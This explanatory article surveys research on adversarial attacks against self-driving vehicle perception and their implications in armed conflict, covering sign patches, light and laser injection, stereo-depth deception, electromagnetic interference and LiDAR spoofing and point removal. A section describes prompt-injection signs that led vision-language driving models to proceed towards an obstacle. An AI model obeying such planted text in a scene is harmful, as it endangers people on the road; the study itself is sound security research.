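# Adversarial attacks on self-driving vehicles' perception in armed conflict

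## How does a self-driving vehicle perceive, and what counts as an adversarial input?

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving vehicle for all or part of a journey. It relies on a description of the vehicle's surroundings and position, which the perception stack rebuilds many times a second. The perception stack consists of the sensors and the programs that turn their raw measurements into this description. Anyone who can corrupt the description can influence the driving without touching the vehicle. An adversarial input is an object, pattern, signal or message designed to cause a chosen error in a perception stack.

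Research on adversarial inputs in driving is recent. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving software, dates the earliest paper to 2017. That paper argued that such inputs were not a cause for concern. Two papers in 2018 then demonstrated attacks on camera-based object detection using physical objects, and the field grew quickly.

Evidence comes from simulation, tests on a single component such as an object detector, tests on a whole vehicle, and use in war, and none of these can replace the others. Only about a quarter of the work that Shen and colleagues surveyed measured any effect on driving, in simulation or with a real car, while the rest tested components alone.

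### One obstacle, from sensor to brake

A crash that involved no attacker produced an unusually detailed public record of how a self-driving car's perception system processed an obstacle. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before impact from the car's data.

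Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car at 44 mph, and Uber's software labelled her a vehicle. Four tenths of a second later the LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, detected an unknown object. Over the next four seconds the label switched back and forth between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. The next stage, tracking, links successive detections into a history of where an object has been. The software dropped this history whenever the label changed, so each time it treated the woman as a new object with no known motion. Prediction, which projects an object's path from its label and history, therefore had her either standing still or travelling up the neighbouring lane as a vehicle would, and neither path crossed the car's.

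The planning software responded only 1.5 seconds before impact, when the prediction put her partly in the car's lane and the software plotted a course around her. About 0.3 seconds later she was fully in the way, and that course no longer worked. Uber had built in a one-second pause before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften a collision.

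The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the human operator, who was distracted by her phone and failed to monitor the road and the system, and that failings at Uber contributed. The company later changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's label changed, and braked to reduce the force of a crash.

The car reported no sensor failure on that trip. Its software misinterpreted good measurements, which suggests that an attacker need not blind a vehicle's sensors. It may be enough to make the software keep changing its classification of an object. The one-second pause also reflects a trade-off that applies to other self-driving vehicles. If the software brakes readily for objects it is unsure about, an attacker can easily stop the vehicle with a false obstacle, but waiting for confirmation leaves less time to react to a real obstacle in disguise.

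The same car divided the work among its sensors in a common way. Its eleven cameras supplied colour and shape, which the software needed to classify objects and to read signs and traffic lights. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on perception, notes that cameras are cheap and sharp but do badly in low light. The single LiDAR unit on the roof gave precise three-dimensional positions out to more than 100 metres. The eight radars reached up to 180 metres. Radar measures speed directly and works in fog and rain, but it gives a coarser picture.

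Designers use GNSS (satellite navigation systems such as GPS and Galileo) and an inertial unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, to track a vehicle's position. GNSS gives an absolute position, which the inertial unit can keep updating when the satellite signal is lost, though its error grows with time. The Uber car used GPS only to establish where it was when self-driving mode came on, then relied mainly on matching LiDAR readings to a stored map. The damage a false satellite signal can do therefore depends on the design. Most vehicles combine several of these sources into one estimate, a step called sensor fusion, which may or may not catch a false reading.

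Uber's software was modular, with separate stages for detection, tracking, prediction and planning, each passing a readable result to the next. In 2022 Shen and colleagues reported that industry overwhelmingly preferred this design because engineers can debug it and write fixed safety rules into it. They described end-to-end models, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, as suitable only for demonstrations. That judgement is now out of date. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) describes an industry trend towards end-to-end designs and cites Tesla's decision to leave out LiDAR and radar and rely on cameras. It also covers vision-language driving models such as DriveVLM and CarLLaVA, which use networks trained on both images and text to interpret a scene and plan from it. An end-to-end network does not have to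 produce a list of objects that an engineer could cross-check, and an attacker has fewer separate stages to get an error past.

### What makes an input adversarial

Plenty of things make a perception stack fail. An adversarial input differs from the others in that someone designed it against the stack.

Failures caused by bad weather are not adversarial, because nobody directs the weather. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) leaves them to functional testing, which checks that a vehicle does its job. A developer can estimate how often snow makes a detector fail by driving through a few winters, but no such frequency exists for an opponent who finds the worst case and then repeats it.

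Ordinary camouflage makes an object resemble its background, chiefly to human eyes. An adversarial pattern exploits what a model has learned, so it can work even if it looks garish to a person. If an army tests its camouflage nets against the enemy's object detectors and keeps the ones that defeat them, those nets also count as adversarial inputs.

An adversarial input reaches the vehicle from outside, through its sensors or radio, as a genuine input would. Network intrusion instead puts the attacker inside the vehicle's computers, where they can rewrite sensor data or commands. Researchers do not always separate the two. For example, the taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues includes malware that adds noise to an object detector's output.

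Physical destruction is the easiest to separate from adversarial inputs, because a mine or a bullet through the LiDAR breaks the vehicle without deceiving it. Jamming is a harder case. It drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver loses a measurement, whereas spoofing replaces the measurement by sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Jamming still belongs to the subject because an attacker can often predict what a vehicle will do without the measurement, and may want it to do that.

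### Why small changes can have large effects

The attacker's problem has a compact general form:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; J(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)$$

Here *x* is the input, such as the pixel values of a camera frame, *y* is the correct answer, and *θ* are the model's learned parameters. *J* is the loss, a number that is large when the model's output is wrong. Training adjusts *θ* to make the loss small. The attacker leaves *θ* unchanged and looks for a change *δ* to the input, from a set *S* of permitted changes, that makes the loss large. In laboratory work, *S* usually contains only changes that alter each pixel value by at most some small amount *ε*.

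*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple argument that a tiny *δ* can change a model's decision. Take a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs (a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels) and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Shift each input by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0. If a score above zero means "obstacle", a frame that scored 0.5 now scores −0.5.

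Random disturbance of the same size has almost no effect. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel. The expected change is zero and the typical change is about 0.01, a hundredth of the change from the coordinated shift. The ratio of the coordinated effect to the random one grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and a real camera frame has millions. A model can therefore pass extensive tests with random noise and still be vulnerable to a deliberately chosen change. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) likewise treats high dimension, common in image problems, as a potential cause of adversarial examples in linear classifiers.

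Goodfellow and colleagues also showed the effect in practice on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones that people could still read easily.

It is well established that deep networks have this weakness, but researchers dispute whether the same argument explains it. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, reasoning that such networks behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that it fails, since the networks examined were less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews rival accounts, including the idea that models learn features that predict the right answer in ordinary data but break under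 slight changes. The worked example is best read as proof that small changes can add up, and at most a partial explanation of why they do so in a modern detector.

The formula overstates the attacker's control in one respect, because nobody standing by a road can adjust every pixel of a passing camera's image. An attacker can change one object or one signal by as much as they like, but the change has to work at different distances and angles and in different lighting. The set *S* therefore becomes the set of things that someone can physically build or transmit. Shen and colleagues treat this limit as one of two gaps between an attack on a model and an attack on a vehicle. The other is that a detector's mistake may not affect how the vehicle drives, because it may happen too far away to matter or the tracker may smooth it over. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and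 Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, complain that papers on sensor attacks seldom establish whether the vehicle would do anything dangerous.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

Calling a vehicle vulnerable or secure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker is trying to do and with what means. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but for attacks on vehicles, distance also matters.

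Attackers aim to crash a vehicle, stop it, divert it, or hide something from it. They can achieve most of these goals by causing one of two errors. A hiding attack makes the system miss something real, such as a stationary lorry, and can cause a collision. A creation attack makes the system report something that is not there, and typically makes the vehicle brake hard or stop. Attacks on lane markings or positioning can send a vehicle the wrong way without hiding or inventing an obstacle.

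The civilian literature rates a standstill as the mildest outcome. Shen and colleagues classify it as "mobility degradation" and mention delay and congestion. In a war, a halted supply truck is a fixed target, and on a narrow road it also blocks the vehicles behind it. This is hard to design against because a stop is also the usual minimal-risk condition, the stable state that an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue safely. To force a stop, an attacker may only need to make the vehicle's software classify its sensor data as unreliable.

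Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. A white-box attack is made with full knowledge of the model, and a black-box attack with no knowledge of its internals. Two thirds of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' survey were white-box and fewer than a tenth were black-box; the rest assumed partial knowledge. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar tend to rely on white-box assumptions. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task. An attacker who lacks knowledge of the target can therefore develop an attack on a substitute model, though it does not always work on the target.

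An attack on a vehicle's perception can begin well before the journey. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish attacks on the training data, on the model itself and on the live input. Curran and colleagues divide attacks on live input into indirect ones, which alter the scene, and direct ones, which inject a signal into the sensor. The two types differ in how close the attacker must be and how much risk the attacker takes. An attacker can leave an altered object by the road and go away. A laser or radio signal has to reach a moving sensor at the right moment, so the source or its operator must usually be within range, and a transmitter may give away its position. Satellite navigation signals are so weak when they arrive that a distant transmitter can interfere with them over a wide area. Tampering with training data doesn't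 require anyone to be at the scene.

### What a war changes

The surveys above deal almost entirely with civilian cars in peacetime. Few experiments address what changes in a war, so that has to be inferred from how the attacks work.

The biggest difference between peacetime and war is how much an attacker can learn about the vehicle. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues concede that white-box access may not be very practical in the real world, which is a fair reason to discount many results in peacetime. It is a weaker reason in war, when an army can recover a vehicle left on the battlefield, measure its sensors, test inputs against it at leisure and, unless the maker has protected the software well, extract the models. A state also has laboratories and can buy the civilian version of a vehicle on the open market. What it learns may hold for every vehicle running the same software until the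 next update.

Attackers in armed conflict may also be less restrained than researchers. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest danger and legal limits as reasons why most researchers test attacks only in simulation. A belligerent willing to accept casualties can try a method on live traffic, watch what happens and try again. It can also tolerate a low success rate if each attempt costs little and one wreck is enough to block a road.

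Every automated vehicle has an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is designed to work. For Uber's test car, these were mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and no heavy rain or snow. Shelling destroys the kerbs, signs and buildings that such a car compares with its map, and leaves craters and rubble that may resemble nothing in the training data. A vehicle could fail in these conditions without an attack, and a deliberate attack would be hard to distinguish from the effects of this damage. Losing communications adds to the problem. The Uber car had a mobile-data link, partly to authenticate its exchanges with remote servers, and a fleet that relies on remote staff to free stuck vehicles loses that help when the network goes down.

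These pressures affect two kinds of target. The first is civilian fleets of robotaxis and trucks, which drive on public roads, often with passengers aboard or pedestrians close by. Their makers designed them to cope with accidents and petty crime more than with attacks by an enemy army. Khan and colleagues describe the vehicles' sensor suite of camera, LiDAR and radar as relatively standardised, which helps both researchers and attackers.

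Uncrewed ground vehicles are military land vehicles with no one aboard, driven remotely, by software or by both. Published attack research rarely covers them. Of the 21 studies that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues selected, 18 concern cars and three concern drones. Khan and colleagues exclude robots and other uncrewed vehicles from their survey because many have very different and sometimes simpler perception systems, and some rely heavily on satellite and inertial positioning. Results from cars may therefore not transfer to uncrewed ground vehicles. If a soldier drives the vehicle by watching a video feed, there is no object detector for an adversarial pattern to fool, but jamming the radio link could stop the vehicle.

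## How can cameras and vision models be misled?

An attacker can mislead a vehicle's cameras or vision models by altering objects and markings in view, adding light to the scene, disturbing the sensor or its lens, or displaying text to a model that processes it. The evidence for these methods is uneven. Researchers have tested altered signs against production cars, but most work on electromagnetic interference has used only single sensors or simulated images.

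### Altered objects and markings

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to make a vision model make mistakes. A detector adds up evidence from across an object, so a strong disturbance in one area can outweigh the evidence from the rest.

A car's view of an adversarial patch changes as the car approaches, so designers compute the patch to work across a range of expected views. The patch tends to fail outside that range.

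Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put stickers on a stop sign that caused a classifier to label it as a speed-limit sign in most frames filmed from a moving car. They tested only the classifier, so the result did not show how a car would drive. A year later Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, tested a whole vehicle by placing small stickers on the road. A Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system detected them as a lane marking and steered towards the oncoming lane. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its altered speed-limit signs worked under real driving conditions, even though the attackers had no knowledge of the system's internals.

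Gupta and Passerone describe later attacks on other targets. A road pattern resembling dirt misleads lane-centring software, and posters on the road surface make camera-based detectors report objects that are not there. A patch on a car's bonnet hides the car from a detector, and another pattern hides pedestrians from infrared detectors. The road patterns are meant to look ordinary to people, which would matter on a supply route where soldiers check for anything out of place. Some of the tests were far from real road conditions. One team tested its vehicle camouflage on a one-tenth scale model and in a simulator. Patterns on military vehicles meant to mislead the cameras of drones overhead rely on the same principle.

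Viewing angle usually limits these attacks, but a designer can also exploit it. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage pattern whose effect changes with the angle. As the viewpoint shifts from frame to frame, the errors add up to a false trajectory, which the driving software then plans around. In one case the software abandoned an overtaking manoeuvre. The experiments used recorded datasets and simulation, and other combinations of sensors and software might respond differently, according to the study.

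### Which attacks work on production cars?

Most published success rates come from tests on academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested whether the attacks also work on cars that people can buy. The researchers drove four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years towards altered signs on an empty rooftop car park. All four were from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States.

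The team concentrated on attacks that aim to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the car. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to its driver when it should have. Because the manufacturers keep their models secret, the researchers computed the patterns on two openly available detectors and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars. They reproduced three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already transferred between models in physical tests. RP2 comes from the 2018 stop-sign research.

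Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, sign and car. Only two of the 30 worked, both against stop signs on the same car, and they worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

| Attack | Transfer success in its original paper | Combinations that worked on production cars | White-box success, averaged over distance | White-box success, allowing for sign memory |
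|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Published results did not reliably predict how well an attack would work on these cars. FTE failed in every combination, even though it had the best transfer rate and its designers had reported success against an unnamed production car. RP2 worked every time in one combination despite having the worst transfer rate. An attacker who has never handled the target car therefore cannot easily tell which attack to use.

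The last column of the table reflects a test in which Wang and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for no more than about three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

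This kind of memory makes hiding attacks harder and creation attacks easier. A hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise register the sign, while a creation attack only has to work once. Suppose the approach to a sign contains *m* such moments, and the attack succeeds at moment *j* with probability *f<sub>j</sub>*. If the moments are independent, the chances of overall success are:

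$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad P_{\text{create}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each of five moments. A hiding attack that must work at all five succeeds about 3% of the time, while a creation attack that needs to work only once succeeds about 97% of the time. The usual method of averaging over frames would give 50% for both.

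The distance at which an attack works least well therefore matters more than its average success. In white-box tests, RP2 hid a stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. FTE worked well close up, but hid the sign in only 3% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. A car could detect the sign at either attack's weak distance and keep it in memory.

A faster car also has fewer chances to register a sign. Safety limits in the car park kept the test cars to 5 mph. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than four at 30 mph. The researchers also tested on sunny afternoons, when the signs were easy to see. Their results may therefore understate how well hiding attacks work at normal speeds or in poor light, although speed and darkness could also make the pattern less effective.

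Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason why so many attacks failed, but it cannot be the only one, because the one car in their tests without this memory resisted all six attacks against it. Two attacks also worked on another car even though it did remember signs. Differences between the cars' models and the substitute models probably explain much of the failure. The formula treats each moment as independent, but an attack that works at one distance will often work at the next, so hiding would be somewhat easier, and creation somewhat harder, than the formula predicts.

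The team did not test creation attacks on the cars, but it compared the creation and hiding versions of SIB on six academic models that the attacker had not designed the patterns for. After allowing for memory of signs, the creation attack succeeded 64% of the time and the hiding attack 12%. If a vehicle remembers signs, a false sign can keep affecting it after the sign is out of view.

### Projected and injected light

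An attacker who cannot reach an object may still be able to change how it is lit. Gupta and Passerone report an experiment in which reflected sunlight made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h, and another team caused misclassification with shadows. Both methods depend on the weather and the sun's position. Retroreflective patches, which send light back towards its source, look unremarkable by day but interfere with sign recognition at night, when the vehicle's own headlights illuminate them.

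Attackers can also exploit the way a camera records an image. Many cameras read an image row by row, which is called a rolling shutter. A light that flickers too fast for people to notice can appear bright in some rows and dark in others, leaving stripes across the picture. An attack called GhostStripe uses this effect to make a classifier misread a sign that looks normal to a person nearby. Because the attack depends on how the camera reads out the image, the attacker needs to know something about the camera, even if they know nothing about the vision model.

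High-dynamic-range cameras, which combine several exposures to cope with bright and dark areas, have a related weakness. *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight* (Laskov, 2026) describes research in which rapidly pulsing light disrupted this process and left the image too dark, too bright or distorted. The attack works remotely and would be hard to distinguish from simple dazzling. But because it exploits the way the exposures are combined, a camera that tolerates glare well is not necessarily safe.

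Lasers can also add misleading patterns to an image. Earlier laser attacks needed constant adjustment, which made them impractical against a live system. *Blinded by the beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a static version that disrupts object detection without this adjustment. An attacker still has to hit a moving camera with the laser.

Other attacks use light to display false objects. Gupta and Passerone describe electronic displays showing pedestrians, vehicles or speed limits, which can trigger emergency braking or speeding. Purdue University's *Purdue researchers uncover vulnerability in autonomous vehicle vision systems* (2025) describes DetStorm, a method that projects patterns that a detector reports as a large number of objects. Processing them all delays the perception stack, so the vehicle may respond late to a real obstacle even if its software eventually rejects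 the false ones. Projected light is less visible in daylight and fades with distance, so projection attacks are better suited to night or deep shade.

### False distances from stereo cameras

Some vehicles use stereo cameras to judge distance, often as a cheaper alternative to LiDAR. A stereo camera has two lenses a short distance apart. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, a quantity known as the disparity. The distance *Z* is then:

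$$Z = \frac{f B}{d}$$

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the lenses in metres, and *d* is the disparity in pixels. The calculation is reliable only if the software has matched the right points.

Distant obstacles are easier to displace because a small matching error can have a large effect at long range. For a camera with an *fB* of 100, an obstacle 20 metres away has a disparity of 5 pixels. If a false match reduces this by 2 pixels, the software places the obstacle at 33 metres, and if it adds 2 pixels, at 14 metres. The same errors would place an obstacle 5 metres away at 5.6 or 4.5 metres. At both distances, reducing the disparity moves the obstacle more than increasing it by the same amount.

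*DoubleStar* (2021), which claims to be the first attack on stereo cameras in autonomous systems, used light to put a separate glowing spot in each camera's image. The software matched the two spots as though they were a single object and reported an obstacle where there was none. The attack could work at long range and keep the false obstacle in place.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that a repeating pattern can cause the same kind of error more simply. Many points in the pattern look alike, so the software has several plausible matches. They traced the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated, both of which can influence which match the software chooses. An attacker can use this to control the apparent distance of a real obstacle without computing an adversarial pattern for a particular model, so keeping the model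 secret offers little protection.

The researchers tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo images with LiDAR, and two commercial stereo cameras. On one of the cameras, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) adds that when they projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle during a driving test, the perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. The result for speeds of up to 40 km/h comes from simulation.

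A small pattern can be enough to mislead a vision system, according to the University of Florida's account. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that simply repeating a pattern in a small patch did not work, and that the patch needed a more deliberate structure. However, the two studies had different aims. *DepthVanish* tried to make an object disappear from the depth estimate, which may be harder than shifting it.

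Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker, so Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, describes it as a safety problem as well as a security one. For the same reason, a crash investigator would struggle to prove that someone put a repeating pattern by the road on purpose.

### Interference with the sensor and its optics

Radio waves can corrupt an image even after the lens has focused the light correctly. An image sensor turns light into small electrical signals, which its circuits then amplify and convert into numbers. The wiring can act as an aerial, so a strong enough transmission adds a false signal before the conversion. Unlike a laser attack, a radio attack does not need a clear line of sight to the camera.

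Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, used this method to change the brightness of individual pixels in images from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), a type of sensor common in scientific and professional equipment and sometimes found in military systems. Their demonstration disrupted barcode scanning, a much simpler task than driving.

Most vehicle cameras use a different type of sensor, called CMOS. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reports that CMOS sensors are vulnerable too, and gives the example of interference changing the apparent colour of a traffic light. Its picture of this is a synthetic illustration, so it is not evidence that anyone has made a car run a red light.

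Researchers rely on synthetic images because real attacks require specialised equipment and produce data slowly. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, modelled the interference and produced images that were statistically indistinguishable from those of real attacks. Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, created a simulated dataset to study how such interference affects models that interpret traffic scenes. Researchers can use these simulations to test how a model handles a corrupted image, but not whether a transmitter by the road would produce that image in a passing vehicle. The signal weakens with distance, metal bodywork and shielding block part of it, and the vehicle's movement keeps changing its angle to the transmitter.

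Interfering with the lens is easier, provided the attacker can get to the vehicle. A model that estimates distance from a single camera relies on visual cues such as apparent size, and an extra lens in front of the camera changes them. *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) demonstrated this in physical driving scenarios and found that it could affect vehicles with several cameras. According to the study, LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic sensors can defeat the attack because they measure distance directly.

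Damage to a transparent cover can have a similar effect. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a commercial stereo camera with a scratched glass cover over one side and the other side left clean. The combined distance estimate was still wrong, so the clean side did not prevent the error. Software that cleaned up the image removed only part of the error. In daylight, two of the methods left roughly 30% to 45% of it.

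In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a perspective-shift attack that targets both cameras and LiDAR. Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to put a particular kind of tape over the sensor. The attack's main limitation is that it requires physical contact, though both sensors are accessible from outside the car. Laskov's brief account gives no success rates for different distances, speeds or lighting.

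Lenses, scratches and tape stay with the vehicle, so the attacker does not have to predict where it will drive or keep a beam on it, and can be far away when the error occurs. Attackers can tamper with a parked robotaxi or an unattended supply truck, but not with a guarded vehicle. A crew that inspects the sensors before a journey should find tape, but scratches are harder to interpret in a war zone because dust and debris also damage lenses.

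Thermal cameras detect heat, so they keep working in darkness and smoke, but they also have weaknesses. heise online's *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked* describes University of Florida research that found three, involving image processing, sensor calibration and the behaviour of the lens. Nearby heat sources can trigger these weaknesses, whether or not they were placed deliberately. On a battlefield, burning vehicles and buildings could therefore cause errors without any attack on the cameras.

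### Text that a vision-language model follows

The attacks above make software misjudge an object, a marking or a distance. Vision-language models can also be misled by words in a scene, because they can read. Such a model converts images and written instructions into a shared internal form and reasons over both, so words on a sign can influence its decision much as the operator's instructions do. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker's instruction arrives inside the material the model was asked to examine.

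In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied this attack on drones, a driving model and a small robotic car. The driving model was DriveLM, which works through a series of questions about images from six cameras before choosing an action such as braking or turning. They ran it with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL, on real street scenes in which a wrong command could cause a collision.

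The researchers assumed a black-box attacker who could query the model. The attacker also knew the vehicle's task and the developer's instructions to the model, which is a significant advantage. An automated search then looked for wording and colours that would make the model output the attacker's chosen command across many images. A simple handwritten-style sign often failed. In one example, the model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go on, but changing only the sign's colours made it decide to proceed.

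The optimised signs succeeded in 81.8% of cases with GPT-4o and about 55% with InternVL. The rates were similar on images that the search had not used, at 82% and 51%. The InternVL figure needs some caution because the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 33% of these images even without a sign. GPT-4o did so for only 2%, so nearly all of its errors can be attributed to the sign.

The wording of the signs generally mattered more than their appearance, and signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. Burbano and colleagues think the attack transferred better to GPT-4o because that model is better at recognising text. If they are right, an improvement that helps a vehicle read genuine signs could also make it easier to deceive. Conventional adversarial patches did much worse in a related test of drone landing. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded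 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time.

For the physical test, the team printed the signs and placed another robotic vehicle in front of the small car, so that the right decision was to stop. They photographed the scene with the car's camera from different positions and in different lighting, then recorded the model's command for each photograph. GPT-4o's command was to proceed in 88% to 93% of cases with a sign, depending on the sign's position, and in 4% of cases without one. InternVL's rates were 42% to 54% with a sign and 17% without one. One GPT-4o response included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but the command was still to proceed, with the reason given that the sign suggested it was safe.

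These tests measured a model's answers to photographs, not how a production vehicle behaves in traffic. Burbano and colleagues do not report how success changes with driving speed, or at what distance a sign becomes readable. A model that processes a scene repeatedly might recover from one bad answer or repeat it. The researchers' evidence from a continuous journey comes from a simulated drone. A sign diverted it to an unsafe rooftop in 92% of flights. GPT-4o is also old by 2026, and its successors may respond differently.

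Telling a vehicle to ignore written instructions would prevent this attack, but Burbano and colleagues point out that vehicles sometimes need to follow signs held up by people directing traffic. They add that a public street has no fixed list of people whose instructions a vehicle should trust. Vehicles may also need to follow written signs in a war, when a handwritten board may be the only warning of a mined road or a destroyed bridge.

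## How can LiDAR and radar be made to report false objects or miss real ones?

Unlike cameras, which record the light that reaches them, LiDAR and radar send out a signal and measure what comes back. This means they can work in darkness, but also that an attacker can deceive them by sending a false return.

An attacker can fire a laser at a LiDAR to add false points to its record of the scene or remove genuine ones. An attacker can also do without a laser and place an object that the LiDAR measures correctly but the software fails to recognise.

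### How LiDAR measures distance

Each laser pulse from a LiDAR has to travel to the object and back, so the distance *d* is half the delay *Δt* multiplied by the speed of light *c*:

$$d = \frac{c \, \Delta t}{2}$$

Light travels about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, so a round-trip delay of 100 nanoseconds means the object is 15 metres away. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The LiDAR sensor repeats the measurement in thousands of directions to build a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions, and detection software then looks for objects among the points.

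A LiDAR with a range of 100 metres must wait about 667 nanoseconds after each pulse for reflections to return. A basic sensor treats any pulse of the right wavelength that arrives in that time as a reflection, because it cannot distinguish its own pulses from others. If several arrive, most spinning LiDARs keep only the strongest by default, so a bright enough laser can replace the real reflection.

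The attacker sets a false point's distance by timing when the pulse reaches the LiDAR. The point's direction is harder to control because the LiDAR assigns each point to the direction it was scanning when the pulse arrived.

### False points

The first attack of this kind, in 2015, returned copies of the LiDAR's own pulses. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues point out in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) that this cannot make a false object appear closer than the attacker. If the attacker is 30 metres away, a pulse takes 100 nanoseconds to arrive and its copy takes another 100 to return, so the false point appears at 30 metres or more.

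In 2017 researchers overcame this limit on the Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning LiDAR that fires on a fixed schedule. An attacker who detects one of its pulses can predict the next ones and time a false return to arrive early. But the researchers created only about ten false points, while a car close in front of the sensor produces about 2,000.

Later attackers made up for the shortage of points by exploiting the detection software. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) first tried the earlier method directly against Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, but the system's machine-learning detector made this difficult, according to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020). The 2019 team then computed an arrangement of points that the detector would mistake for an obstacle, and reported a 75% success rate.

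That attack required full knowledge of the detector. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes one that does not, using up to 200 spoofed points. It works because a real car returns few points when it is far away or partly hidden, so detectors have to accept a few points as evidence of a car. The paper also describes an attacker using a false obstacle to keep a vehicle stopped at traffic lights.

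### Removed points

An attacker can use a laser to hide a real object from LiDAR by exploiting two ordinary design choices. First, the LiDAR keeps the strongest return over weaker ones. Second, both the sensor and the driving software discard points that appear very close, usually within about a metre, because measurements at that range are unreliable and often come from the vehicle's own bodywork. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, sent strong false returns that appeared to come from inside this zone. The LiDAR kept these instead of the real reflections, and the filter then deleted the false returns.

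The attacker does not need to know which detection model the vehicle uses, because the points disappear before the detection software receives them. The software's designers can set its minimum distance to zero, but they usually cannot change the minimum inside the LiDAR.

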